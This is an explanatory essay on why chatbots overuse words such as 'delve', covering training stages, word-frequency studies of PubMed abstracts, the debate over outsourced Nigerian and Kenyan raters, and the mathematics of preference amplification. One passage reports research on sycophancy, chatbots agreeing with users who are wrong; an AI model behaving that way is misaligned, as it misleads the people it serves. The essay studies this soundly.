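# Outsourced raters and the English that chatbots write

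## How chatbots are trained to write, and how the argument over "delve" began

Chatbots such as ChatGPT use certain words, of which "delve" is the best known, far more often than people do in the same kind of text. The companies behind these chatbots pay people, known as annotators or raters, to write sample answers and to judge which of two answers is better. Many raters live in Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and other countries where wages are lower and English is used in schools and offices. In April 2024 a newspaper columnist proposed that ChatGPT writes "delve" because its raters do. Judging that proposal requires some knowledge of how a chatbot is built and where in that process a rater's own English could influence its writing.

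### The training steps

A large language model begins as a text predictor. Its developer gathers a huge quantity of writing (web pages, books, articles) and repeatedly adjusts the model so that it assigns a higher probability to the word that came next, which produces a base model. Given the first half of a scientific abstract, a base model will write a plausible second half, in roughly the style of the abstracts in its training text. Given a question, it may write an answer or more questions, because its training text also includes lists of questions.

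To get a model that reliably answers, the developer trains it further on demonstrations, which are sample answers written by people for the model to imitate. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) describes this stage as showing the model sample dialogues so that it picks up the structure of a conversation. The prediction procedure stays much the same, but the text is now a small, chosen set.

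Preference training comes next. The model produces two or more answers to one prompt, and a rater marks the better one or ranks them. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses many of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts how much raters would like a given answer. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers more often. A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), adjusts the chatbot directly on the choices, without reinforcement learning (Juzek and Ward, 2025, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*). The result is the tuned model, which companies label "chat" or "instruct" and which the public uses.

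A rater's English can influence a chatbot's English in two ways, through demonstrations and through choices. Raters who write demonstrations put their own words into the training text. Raters who only choose between answers write nothing, so they can make "delve" more frequent only if the model already uses it sometimes and they tend to pick the answers that contain it, whether or not they notice. In their 2025 paper, Juzek and Ward suppose that this preference may be too slight to have been noticed, but that it still shows in the finished model after training has added up a great many choices.

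As Juzek and Ward complained in 2024, developers largely keep the training text, the details of fine-tuning and the identity of the raters to themselves, even for models that anyone can download. Much of the argument over "delve" therefore relies on indirect evidence, mostly word counts.

### Varieties of English, and how to read a word count

A variety of English is the English of a country or community, with its own vocabulary, grammar and sense of what is formal. British, American, Nigerian, Indian and Philippine English are all varieties. Varieties often differ less in which words exist than in how often and where people use them. "Delve" is in any English dictionary, and the dispute is over whether it is more likely to appear in a business email from Lagos than in one from London.

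To compare frequencies across collections of different sizes, linguists count occurrences per million words:

$$\text{occurrences per million} = \frac{\text{times the word appears}}{\text{total words in the collection}} \times 1{,}000{,}000$$

In the abstracts on PubMed, a public database of biomedical literature, "of" appears about 38,600 times per million words. Stylistic words such as "intricate" appear fewer than ten times per million. For words that rare, a percentage can mislead, because a rise from 0.1 to 1 per million is an increase of 900 per cent, yet hardly anyone will come across the word. It helps to look at the rates before and after the rise as well as the percentage.

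### The rise in scientific writing

According to Juzek and Ward, "delves" appeared 0.21 times per million words in PubMed abstracts from 2020 and 14.38 times per million in those from 2024, a nearly seventyfold rise. The abstracts in their collection average a little under 200 words, so the word went from appearing in about one abstract in 24,000 to about one in 360.

Juzek and Ward searched 26.7 million abstracts, about 5.2 billion words, rather than starting from "delves". They found about 7,300 words whose frequency had risen significantly between 2020 and 2024. Many of the increases had an obvious cause (as with "omicron"), so they worked down the list from the steepest rise, discarding such cases, until they had 50 words with no evident reason to spike. Then they had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries, and kept only the words that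 ChatGPT used significantly more than the human authors had. That left 21 words, four of which are in the table, in occurrences per million, with their rates in abstracts that two OpenAI models wrote for Juzek and Ward.

| Word | PubMed 2020 | PubMed 2024 | Written by ChatGPT-3.5 | Written by GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 0.21 | 14.38 | 183.17 | 23.01 |
| intricate | 6.22 | 44.22 | 163.04 | 316.14 |
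| advancements | 12.49 | 47.17 | 319.37 | 407.59 |
| underscore | 7.42 | 36.40 | 18.12 | 1365.08 |

The published rate of "delves" lies between the old human rate and ChatGPT's, as one would expect if some scientists used ChatGPT and others did not. "Underscore" is more frequent in the published abstracts of 2024 than in the abstracts that ChatGPT-3.5 wrote. No mixture of older human text and that model's text could produce this, so presumably scientists were also using other models and other prompts. The two right-hand columns show how much the list of overused words depends on the model. Almost all of the 21 words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT came out, so chatbots sped up an existing trend.

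Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues used no machine-written samples in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025; preprint 2024). They adapted the idea of excess mortality, in which epidemiologists compare deaths in a pandemic with the number expected from earlier years. For each word, they measured the share of abstracts that contained it, drew a straight line through the 2021 and 2022 values, and extended the line to 2024. They then compared the observed share, $p$, with the expected share, $q$, using the ratio $p/q$ to pick out rare words and the gap $p - q$ to pick out common ones. "Delves" appeared at 28 times its expected frequency, and the share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected.

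Twenty-eight is well below seventy, probably in part because the PubMed snapshot that Juzek and Ward used ends in early May 2024, and the word was most common in the first months of that year. The baselines also differ, and one figure is based on a count of words, the other on a count of abstracts.

Kobak and colleagues identified words that appeared in abstracts far more often than expected. In 2021, at the peak of the COVID-19 literature, there were 190, nearly all of them words for subject matter, such as "remdesivir". In 2024 there were 454, of which 379 were words of style, such as "showcasing", and two thirds of those were verbs. A new research topic would not explain the rise in style words. From sets of such words, the researchers calculated that at least 13.5 per cent of 2024 abstracts had passed through a language model. The figure is a minimum because it leaves out abstracts that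 a chatbot polished without adding any of the listed words.

How far below the truth it was became clearer in 2026. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, worked out the relation explicitly. If a share $\beta$ of papers had a chatbot's help, the observed frequency of a word is

$$q = (1-\beta)\,p_{\text{human}} + \beta\,p_{\text{LLM}}$$

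Here $q$ is the observed share of papers containing the word, and $\beta$ is the share written with machine assistance. The gap $q - p_{\text{human}}$ equals $\beta$ multiplied by $p_{\text{LLM}} - p_{\text{human}}$, so it is smaller than $\beta$ unless every machine-assisted paper contains the word and no human paper does. The word "these", for example, was in 50 per cent of abstracts in December 2025, against an expected 33 per cent. Dividing the 17-point gap by the 67 per cent of abstracts expected to lack the word raises the minimum estimate of $\beta$ to 25 per cent. With sets of words large enough that nearly every assisted text should contain at least one, the estimate for December 2025 reached 68 per cent of abstracts and 89 per cent of full papers.

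Those 89 per cent include papers in which a chatbot was used on only one paragraph. The method also relies on a guess, based on the trend from 2018 to 2022, about how people would have written in 2025 without chatbots. If scientists now pick up the words from one another, the method counts them as chatbot users. Holzwarth and colleagues think this effect is small, and note that surveys of scientists give similar numbers. But people do seem to be picking up the words. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review of language and perception, cites an analysis in which "delve" and "meticulous" abruptly became more common in podcasts and academic talks after ChatGPT's release.

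The use of "delve" has since declined. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, tracked abstracts on the preprint server arXiv month by month. They found that "delve" and "intricate" began to fall from April 2024, just after researchers had publicly named such words as signs of ChatGPT, while the less conspicuous "significant" kept rising. Another group had attributed the fall to GPT-4o, a new model released in May. Geng and Trotta argue that a new model's effect would have appeared later, and that abstract writers were more likely removing the word themselves. The timing supports their explanation, but the drop from 183 to 23 in the table above suggests that newer models also contributed.

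Other habits have taken the place of "delve". *Beyond Via* (2026) reports that newer models such as GPT-5 favour "via" and "beyond" in the titles of papers, and that both words rose above their predicted frequency in real titles only from 2025. According to *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two recent OpenAI models used "rather than" in every paper they were asked to write. The pattern extends to other languages, and *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) lists overused words for all 34.

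### Graham's remark and the replies

The public argument began on 7 April 2024, when Paul Graham, an essayist and co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on X that a stranger had emailed him a project proposal and that he had noticed the word "delve" in it. He added that he disliked the word, but that his point was that it was a sign ChatGPT had written the text. The post drew more than 17 million views, according to *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (Ugwuanyi, 2026). Graham later extended the complaint to "burgeoning". He maintained that such words do not belong to spoken English and that people use them in writing when they want to sound clever.

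TheCable (2024), a Nigerian news site, collected the replies and reported that Graham had called "delve" a word only ChatGPT uses. He had made the weaker claim that it was a sign of ChatGPT, though the effect is much the same for someone whose email he won't read. Several Nigerians replied that the word was ordinary in Nigeria. One user wrote that Nigerians had learned it from their teachers and had used most of the supposed AI words in formal writing before AI existed. The novelist Elnathan John called the remark "dangerous and colonial" and recalled that schools had flogged pupils for speaking their own languages. The linguist Uju Anya compared Graham to professors in Britain and the United States who punish African students for using English the professors don't know. Others worried about students abroad whose teachers already suspected them of cheating.

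One reply came closer to an explanation, suggesting that people who grow up where English is not the everyday spoken language learn it from writing, and so use "written-first" words. In *Delving Into Reader's Digest*, the Nigerian writer Túbọ̀sún gives an example from his childhood in Ìbàdàn, where his father kept a large collection of the magazine. He guesses that Nigerians of that time took much of their English vocabulary from *Reader's Digest*, and that this may be why they say "delve" instead of "dive" and "exorbitant" instead of "expensive". Words that readers first met in print sounded a little grand in conversation, and listeners took this as a sign of learning. He calls all of this conjecture. He also remarks that language models train on the same kinds of magazines, novels and textbooks, so chatbots and Nigerian readers would have learned English from similar sources.

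### Hern's column

On 16 April 2024 Alex Hern, a technology journalist at the *Guardian*, introduced the causal theory into the dispute in a column entitled "How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English". In the central passage, which Ugwuanyi reproduces, Hern observes that ChatGPT uses "delve" more than the internet at large does. He says the word is much more common on the African web, and appears much more often in business English in Nigeria than in England or the United States. The workers who trained the systems, he says, supplied examples of input and output in that same language, and the companies ended up with a system that "writes slightly like an African".

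The strength of the evidence for these steps varies widely. Word counts had already shown the overuse. The passage gives no figure for its claim about Nigerian business English, and Ugwuanyi, who teaches at the University of Nigeria, rejects that claim based on a large collection of news text. In the same collection, "delve into" held at about 1.5 occurrences per million from 2018 to 2022 and jumped to 4.68 in 2023, so the rise was not confined to science. The outsourcing of such work to African countries is partly a matter of public record. Hern inferred the final step, from the raters' English to the chatbot's, because two groups of texts seemed to share a word and a labour arrangement could have spread the word from one to the other. Observing the transfer itself would require the demonstrations and choices that went into ChatGPT, or a comparable model trained on the work of different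 raters.

Hern's concern was at least as much moral as technical. He called it "the final indignity" that if machine prose sounds like African English, then African English sounds like machine prose. Ugwuanyi reads the remark as distaste for an AI that sounds African. It can also be read as sympathy for people whose English now gets them mistaken for bots.

The theory changed as it spread. Two days later the programmer Simon Willison called it "a pretty solid theory" in a short blog post with the same title as the column, *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*. But Willison describes workers voting for the best of several responses, which is preference training, while Hern's passage has them supplying examples, or demonstrations. By December 2025, at least one version of the theory left out the raters. *Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?* (ayjay, 2025) quotes an essay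 that presents Nigerian English as the generally accepted explanation "for some people", and traces the influence to internet text, in which regional usages become general. That influence would affect the base model, before raters were involved.

So "delve comes from Nigeria" can mean at least three things about how a chatbot acquires a word, and the PubMed counts cannot show which of them, if any, is true. The counts would look the same whether the word came from raters in Lagos, raters in Ohio or old magazines. In 2025 Juzek and Ward treated it as established that language models overuse certain words, and later measurements have confirmed this. Whether the raters' variety of English causes the overuse is still an open question.

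## The competing explanations and what each predicts

The rater-imprint explanation is the claim that chatbots write as they do because of the variety of English their raters use. It holds for a given model and a given habit only if all four of these statements are true:

1. People from Nigeria, Kenya or the other countries in question wrote the demonstrations, or made the choices between answers, for that model.
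2. Their variety of English has the habit more than other varieties do.
3. They bring the habit to the work, by writing that way in demonstrations or by picking answers written that way.
4. Training passes the habit on, strongly enough to account for how often the chatbot shows it.

Each of these four statements needs its own evidence. A payroll record from Nairobi could show who did the work, but not how those people write. If each statement independently has a 70 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 24 per cent.

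Raters do several kinds of work, and only some of it is likely to shape a chatbot's prose. Labelling abusive text for a safety filter, for example, helps a model recognise abuse but has little to do with how it phrases a cover letter. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that most public evidence about strain among these workers comes from safety labelling and content moderation, and much less from ranking answers. They add that the same workers may rotate between safety work and ranking.

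The rater-imprint explanation could be wrong about "delve" and still be right about another habit. *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models* (Chooi, 2026) looks at contractions. Most Nigerians learn English at school rather than at home, and a formal manner marks a person as educated, so Nigerian writers tend to write "it is" where Americans write "it's". Rohit Aggarwal, a University of Utah professor whose LinkedIn post Ugwuanyi quotes, wondered whether ChatGPT's elaborate politeness in emails came from Nigerian raters. Having many habits to choose from also makes the explanation hard to refute, since anyone who tries enough of them will find one that fits by chance.

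People don't always want a machine to write the way they do, so raters' own English may not match what they prefer in a chatbot's answers. A Nigerian who writes "delve" might find it pompous in a chatbot's answer, while an American who never writes it might think it shows care.

### Imitation and choice

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, describes a process in which raters compare answers from a model that has already learned from demonstrations. Preference training starts from that model and changes it according to the raters' choices, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

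A model that copies its demonstrations well uses a word about as often as it appears in them. In Juzek and Ward's word counts, ChatGPT-3.5 used "delves" in abstracts about 870 times as often as biomedical scientists had in 2020. If its demonstrations came from people who used the word ten times as often as those scientists, copying them would explain a tenfold rise and leave a factor of 87 unexplained. A model might also pick up a general manner from its demonstrations, such as sounding formal, and overdo it, but simple copying won't produce a rise of this size.

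Training on choices has no such ceiling, provided that the model already uses the word sometimes. Willison's retelling of the theory, which involves votes, can therefore explain a very large increase better than Hern's version, which involves demonstrations.

### How a slight preference can grow

The standard mathematics of preference training gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score, the reward $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for turning scores into choices, gives the probability that a rater prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$:

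$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Only the gap between the rewards matters, and equal rewards give 50 per cent. Writing $p$ for this probability and solving for the gap gives

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In an experiment by Juzek and Ward, raters chose the abstract with more of the suspect words 52.4 per cent of the time. The reward gap is then $\ln(0.524/0.476)$, or about 0.096.

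The developer next looks for the model that earns the highest average reward, minus the penalty for drift. A number, $\beta$, sets how heavy the penalty is. Rafailov and colleagues give the solution:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ before preference training, and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ is the probability afterwards. $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. It is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when one answer is compared with another, and the ratio between the two answers changes by a factor of

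$$\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right) = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For a 52.4 per cent preference, $p/(1-p)$ is 1.10. With $\beta$ at 0.1, training raises this ratio to the tenth power, which makes the favoured wording about 2.6 times likelier, relative to the other, than it was before training. With $\beta$ at 0.02, the exponent is 50 and the factor is about 120. Both values of $\beta$ are illustrative. DPO has the same optimum, so the arithmetic applies to both methods.

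The exaggeration arises because the developer trains the model to maximise reward, not to copy raters' tastes faithfully. Without the penalty, a model at the optimum would use the favoured wording every time, however slight the preference. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) adds that the result depends on the starting model. Even with $\beta$ at 1, training reproduces the raters' proportions only if the starting model gave the two answers equal probability.

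How much a reader would notice depends on how common the wording was to begin with. The table applies the formula to three starting frequencies, assuming only two possible wordings.

| Favoured wording before training | After, with β = 0.1 | After, with β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72% | 99% |
| 1% | 2.6% | 55% |
| 0.01% | 0.026% | 1.2% |

The same calculation can be run backwards to estimate how strongly raters must have preferred a word. Suppose ChatGPT-3.5 had used "delves" at the scientists' rate before preference training. To multiply that rate by 870, raters would have had to prefer the word about 66 per cent of the time with $\beta$ at 0.1, or about 53 per cent with $\beta$ at 0.02. For "intricate", which the chatbot used 26 times as often as the scientists, the figures are 58 and 52 per cent. Raters could plausibly have preferred "delves" 53 per cent of the time, but a two-to-one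 preference is hard to believe. The mechanism's plausibility therefore depends on $\beta$, a training setting of the kind companies tend not to disclose.

### Where real training departs from the arithmetic

These figures assume that the two answers differ only in the wording at issue. The abstracts in the experiment differed in several words at once, so the gap of 0.096 is for all of those words combined. If five words contributed equally, each would have a gap of about 0.019, and a $\beta$ of 0.02 would make each word 2.6 times more likely instead of 120 times.

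They also assume that one preference describes all the raters, although developers pool the work of many people. A pooled 52.4 per cent could mean that every rater leans slightly towards the wording, or that a tenth of them choose it 74 per cent of the time and the rest have no preference. If raters with the 52.4 per cent leaning did only a quarter of the work, and the rest had no preference, the pooled figure would fall to 50.6 per cent, and the factor at a $\beta$ of 0.02 would fall from about 120 to 3.3. The rater-imprint explanation therefore depends heavily on how much of the work Nigerian or Kenyan raters did, and not just on whether they took part.

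Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk explain that when a developer pools raters' choices, quirks that vary from rater to rater in no particular direction cancel out as the number of choices grows. A leaning in one direction remains. A shared variety of English could produce such a leaning, but so could a shared deadline, age group or set of instructions.

Real training only approaches the optimum. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the same formula and treats it as an idealisation, which practical methods approximate if they run long enough on a flexible enough model. (The paper attaches $\beta$ to the reward instead of the penalty, so a large $\beta$ there corresponds to a small one here.) A reward model might also fail to detect a gap as small as 0.096, or might inflate it.

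Their paper is about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with a user who is wrong, but part of the analysis applies to any trait of an answer. Under light optimisation, a trait becomes more common if answers that have it earn a higher average reward than answers that lack it, even if raters don't care about the trait itself. If a model mostly writes "delve" in its longer and better organised answers, and raters like those answers, then "delve" becomes more common too. A rise in "delve" after preference training does not prove that anyone liked the word. Under heavy optimisation, comparing averages can give the wrong prediction, because a few answers with extremely high rewards can matter more than the average.

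The amplification is therefore possible, but its size is unknown. Juzek and Ward cite work on bold type and emoji in which subtle differences in preference led to substantial differences in how models behaved, so the effect occurs in practice. But amplification works on any shared preference, whatever produced it, and most of the rival explanations also involve it.

### The rival explanations

Juzek and Ward begin their list of possible causes with the training text. Chatbots use "delve" more than scientists do, but perhaps no more than the text on which the base model was trained. If so, the habit was there before any rater saw an answer. A request for scientific prose might also prime the model to use words like "intricate", which it associates with that kind of writing, but Juzek and Ward note that the association would still need explaining. The design of the model and its algorithms,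 such as the one that cuts text into units, might also favour some words over others, but they point out that this wouldn't explain why it favours these particular words.

*The Last Fingerprint* (2026) ties chatbot prose, especially its em dashes, to markdown, the plain-text markup programmers use for headings, lists and emphasis. It separates what a base model already tends to do from what preference training strengthens. Unlike Hern, it describes the raters as people drawn disproportionately from technical and educated groups, who reward prose that looks well organised, though a graduate in Nairobi could fit both descriptions.

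Chatbots can also pick up habits from other chatbots. Juzek and Ward expect today's overused words to enter the training text of later models. Developers may copy more directly by having a tuned model supply the preference data. Rafailov and colleagues mention work of this kind, in which people contributed only written criteria. Copying would explain how a habit reached a model whose developer never hired anyone in Africa, but not how the first model acquired it.

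Under the rating-task explanation, raters still shape the chatbot's vocabulary, but their variety of English is irrelevant. Juzek and Ward suggest that poorly paid raters working under time pressure may judge an answer by its words, because words are quicker to assess than content. "Intricate" and "underscore" look like the vocabulary of someone who knows the subject. Juzek and Ward doubt that scientific prose played much of a part, and think it more likely that raters judged academic writing in general and the preference carried over to abstracts. If this explanation is right, hurried raters in Ohio would choose much as hurried raters in Lagos do, though outsourcing could still affect ratings through pay and deadlines.

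Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk extend the explanation based on working conditions, proposing that the same person may choose differently under sustained stress or distress. They focus mainly on emotional tone, not vocabulary. They present this as a hypothesis to test and make no claim about any particular chatbot's history.

Raters also tend to be young. Most of the overused words were already spreading before ChatGPT, so Juzek and Ward suggest that young raters may have passed on their generation's taste in words. A young workforce in Lagos fits this explanation and the rater-imprint explanation equally well, so telling them apart would require comparing younger and older raters from the same place.

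Companies also tell raters what to reward. According to Ugwuanyi, the instructions typically stress correctness, accuracy and consistency, which in practice promotes standard English. Ugwuanyi cites research by Wang and colleagues with raters from India, Kenya, Nepal, the Philippines, Nigeria and the United States, who felt constrained by strict rules based on Western norms. Such rules tend to remove the raters' own English, which counts against the idea that raters simply reward what they would write themselves. Ugwuanyi uses this to explain why chatbots favour standard English, not why they write "delve", and still thinks that raters' English inevitably has some influence on the data, though perhaps not yet a significant one. Guidelines don't explain the overused words well, because "examines" is as correct as "delves into" and a rule about correctness gives no reason to choose between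 them. Such a rule would better explain why chatbots use few contractions, since a cautious rater might well treat those as mistakes.

Perhaps nobody preferred the words. A reward model learns from a limited number of choices, then scores answers unlike any that the raters saw. If it happens to overrate "delve", training will push the chatbot to write "delve". Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk review earlier research in which hard optimisation against a flawed reward made models worse at what the raters had wanted. Similar failures occur under DPO. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the drift penalty exists partly to limit this problem, by keeping the chatbot close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. If such errors are accidents, two companies should not often make the same one. Juzek and Ward have the impression that ChatGPT and Llama, Meta's family of models, overuse many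 of the same words. If they are right, accident is a poor explanation, unless the reward models learned from similar data or one chatbot copied the other.

On the shared-schooling explanation, chatbots write like people from former British colonies because both learned from the same sort of formal English, the people through teachers and books and the base models through their training text. Nothing passed from the raters to the chatbot. Some of the Nigerians who answered Graham made part of this argument, Túbọ̀sún guessed at it when he wrote about *Reader's Digest*, and the Kenyan writer Marcus Olang' has argued it from his own education. It explains well why readers mistake a Kenyan for a chatbot. It explains less well how often chatbots use "delve", because a model that learned from the same books as a Nigerian pupil should use the word about as often as the books do. Explaining the excess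 requires something later in training that favours formal words, such as hurried raters.

Juzek and Ward think several causes probably act together, and the formula for the optimum shows how they could. The training text and demonstrations determine $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the raters' choices and any errors in the reward model determine $r$, and the two effects multiply. A word that formal books had already made fairly common would need only a slight preference from raters.

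### What would tell them apart

The simplest way to test whether the training text is the cause is to compare a base model with its tuned version. If the base model uses the words about as often as people do and the tuned version uses them far more, the training text cannot be the whole explanation. Recent base models complicate the test, because their training text includes chatbot prose. A rise after tuning is also much weaker evidence for any particular alternative, because it could come from the raters' variety of English, their haste, their age, their instructions or a faulty reward model.

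Another test is to show the same pairs of answers to raters in rich countries, with the same pay and deadline. If Americans under those conditions favour the same words as Nigerians, the preference doesn't depend on Nigerian English. A developer could also train a model without African raters and see whether the overuse disappears. If it persisted, the result would be hard to interpret, because raters in the Philippines or India might have similar habits, or the model might have copied an earlier chatbot.

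"Delve" is a poor test word because nearly every explanation can account for it. Usages specific to one variety of English would be better tests. For Nigerian English, *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig, Smith and colleagues, 2024) lists "oga" for "master", plurals such as "equipments", "I am smelling something burning", and "isn't it" as an all-purpose tag, as in "You like that, isn't it?" If preference training made chatbots write this way more often, only the rater-imprint explanation would readily explain it.

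However, the absence of distinctively Nigerian usages from a chatbot's answers would be weaker evidence than it seems, especially against the idea that Nigerian raters chose between those answers. If a model wrote "equipments" in one answer in ten million before preference training, even a 120-fold increase would bring that to only one in about 83,000, too rare for a reader to notice. The absence would be stronger evidence against the idea that the chatbot copied Nigerian demonstrations, because people who write demonstrations in their own English would put such usages directly into the training text, unless guidelines or editors removed them.

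A better test for choices is a habit that every variety of English has to some degree, such as using contractions. Chooi raises the objection that tuning might make any model more formal, whoever the raters are. Researchers can check this by seeing whether a model tuned with other raters changes in the same direction.

In the table, "human rate" means how often people use the overused words in the same kind of text. The second column gives what each explanation predicts raters in rich countries will prefer when they compare answers.

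| Explanation | Base models | Raters in rich countries | Tuned models without African raters | Distinctively Nigerian or Kenyan usages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater-imprint | Human rate | Weaker preference for the words, or none | Less overuse, unless other raters share the habit | More common after tuning, especially if raters wrote demonstrations |
| Training text | Overuse already present | No particular preference | Same overuse | As rare as in the training text |
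| Rating-task | Human rate | Same preference, if equally hurried | Same overuse, if raters are equally hurried | No increase |
| Raters' age | Human rate | Same preference among young raters | Same overuse, if raters are young | No increase |
| Company guidelines | Human rate | Same preference under the same rules | Same overuse under the same rules | Rarer after tuning |
| Reward-model error | Human rate | No particular preference | Overuse, but of different words in different models | No increase, except by accident |
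| Text copied from other models | Overuse in recent models only | No particular preference | Same overuse as in the model copied | Only those that the copied model had |
| Shared schooling | Same rate as in formal writing | No particular preference | Same likeness to school-taught English | Absent, since the likeness is in formal vocabulary |

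## Who rated the models: what papers and reporting document

The rater-imprint explanation holds only if people from Nigeria, Kenya or a similar country wrote a model's demonstrations or chose between its answers. Employment records should make this the easiest part of the argument to settle, but the most detailed published accounts are of models that predate ChatGPT.

### OpenAI's contractors

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest account. It introduced InstructGPT, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) calls the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 people through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, which sells labelled data to AI developers. These workers wrote demonstrations and ranked answers, four to nine at a time.

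Before choosing raters, OpenAI had candidates flag sensitive text, rank answers and write replies to delicate prompts. It looked for roughly 75 per cent agreement with its own researchers and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written replies. It also asked candidates which cultural groups' sensitive speech they felt able to recognise. Choosing raters who agree with the researchers should weaken regional differences in taste, but the screening did not cover vocabulary.

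Nineteen of the raters answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. The percentages for nationality correspond to four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans, and one person each from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. That makes 18 people, none of them Kenyan or Nigerian. The nineteenth presumably skipped the question.

That count leaves out more than half of the team, so it can't rule out a Kenyan or Nigerian member, but it makes a large group of them unlikely. If the 18 were a random draw from 40 people, and two of the 40 were Kenyan or Nigerian, the draw would miss both about 30 per cent of the time. With four, it would miss them all 8 per cent of the time, and with eight, less than 1 per cent. These figures are only a rough guide, because people who answer voluntary surveys are not a random draw.

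One Zimbabwean rater alone could not have had much effect. If one rater in 18 chose a wording 52.4 per cent of the time, the others had no preference, and everyone did the same amount of work, the pooled figure would be 50.13 per cent. With a drift penalty of 0.02, the 120-fold increase calculated earlier would shrink to 1.3-fold.

A broader version of the theory fits the survey better. Ten of the 18 raters came from the Philippines, Bangladesh, India or Zimbabwe, where many people learn English at school and use it at work. If raters' English influenced how InstructGPT writes, the influence is more likely to have come from Philippine or South Asian English than from Nigerian English.

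Fourteen of the 19 raters surveyed were under 35, which is consistent with one rival explanation, Juzek and Ward's suggestion that young raters passed on their generation's taste. Another of their explanations, that poorly paid raters judge by impressive words, fits this group less well. Seventeen of the 19 agreed that the pay was fair and nobody disagreed, although they were answering the company that paid them.

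Ouyang and colleagues give enough detail to estimate how much of the raters' own prose InstructGPT learned from. The raters' demonstrations averaged 38 tokens (words or pieces of words) for prompts that raters had made up and 88 for prompts from customers. They total about 620,000 tokens, or somewhat under half a million words. A phrase that appears 1.5 times per million words, as "delve into" did in Ugwuanyi's news collection before 2023, would probably appear in them once or not at all. Demonstrations on this scale could teach a model to write formally, but could hardly teach it to favor one rare verb.

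Ouyang and colleagues set the drift penalty, $\beta$, to 0.02, the lower of the two values in the earlier calculations. OpenAI's training may have stopped well short of the optimum. For the main InstructGPT models, OpenAI also mixed in ordinary text prediction, which pulls a model back towards its earlier behaviour. Still, the penalty was light enough to let a slight preference grow a great deal.

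Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether the reward model had learned the quirks of particular raters. They divided the raters into five groups and trained reward models on the choices of four. The models predicted the fifth group's choices correctly 69.6 per cent of the time, against 72.4 per cent for raters whose choices they had trained on. So most of what the models learned was common to the team. Ouyang and colleagues do not report leaving out one nationality at a time, which would have tested national taste directly.

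None of this necessarily applies to ChatGPT. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), on an earlier OpenAI project, includes a survey of 21 raters, who were more likely to be White and American. OpenAI's pool therefore changed considerably within two years, and it may have changed again before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. After that, users could rate answers too. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people in 193 countries could do so by January 2024.

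### Anthropic and Meta

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a research model that Anthropic trained mainly on the choices of people in the United States. Anthropic recruited them on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's site for small paid tasks, and added freelancers from Upwork, whose countries the paper does not state. The Mechanical Turk workers supplied 80 to 85 per cent of the regular raters' comparisons each week. Anthropic had also tried international workers on Mechanical Turk. Bai and colleagues considered the international workers' data much worse, based on spot checks rather than a systematic study.

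Anthropic chose its regular raters largely by how they wrote. Staff guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also judge its answers well, so they looked for sophisticated and varied dialogues among the most prolific workers. Roughly 20 people had produced about 80 per cent of the early data, so a few people's tastes could have a large effect. Americans chosen for their sophisticated writing might well like words such as "intricate" as much as people in Lagos do.

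These raters wrote no demonstrations. Late in the project the Upwork freelancers could edit an answer instead of just choosing one, but this affected less than 10 per cent of the final batch. Of the models described here, Anthropic's comes closest to being tuned without African raters, but we can infer little from it about who rated Anthropic's later products.

Meta discloses less in *Llama 2* (2023), its paper on a family of models that anyone could download. It mentions using outside vendors and platforms to collect data but names neither them nor their countries. Meta stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540 because the model's answers were by then often as good as the raters', which suggested that the raters' time was better spent choosing between answers. It also noticed that data from different vendors led to markedly different performance, but it was concerned with the quality of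 answers and reported nothing about their style.

| Model | Demonstrations | Choices | Raters | Known countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (OpenAI, 2022) | About 13,000 | Rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts | About 40, through Upwork and Scale AI | Philippines, Bangladesh, United States and seven others |
| Anthropic's assistant (2022) | None by raters | About 162,000 comparisons | About 30 regulars and a wider pool, through Mechanical Turk and Upwork | United States for Mechanical Turk |
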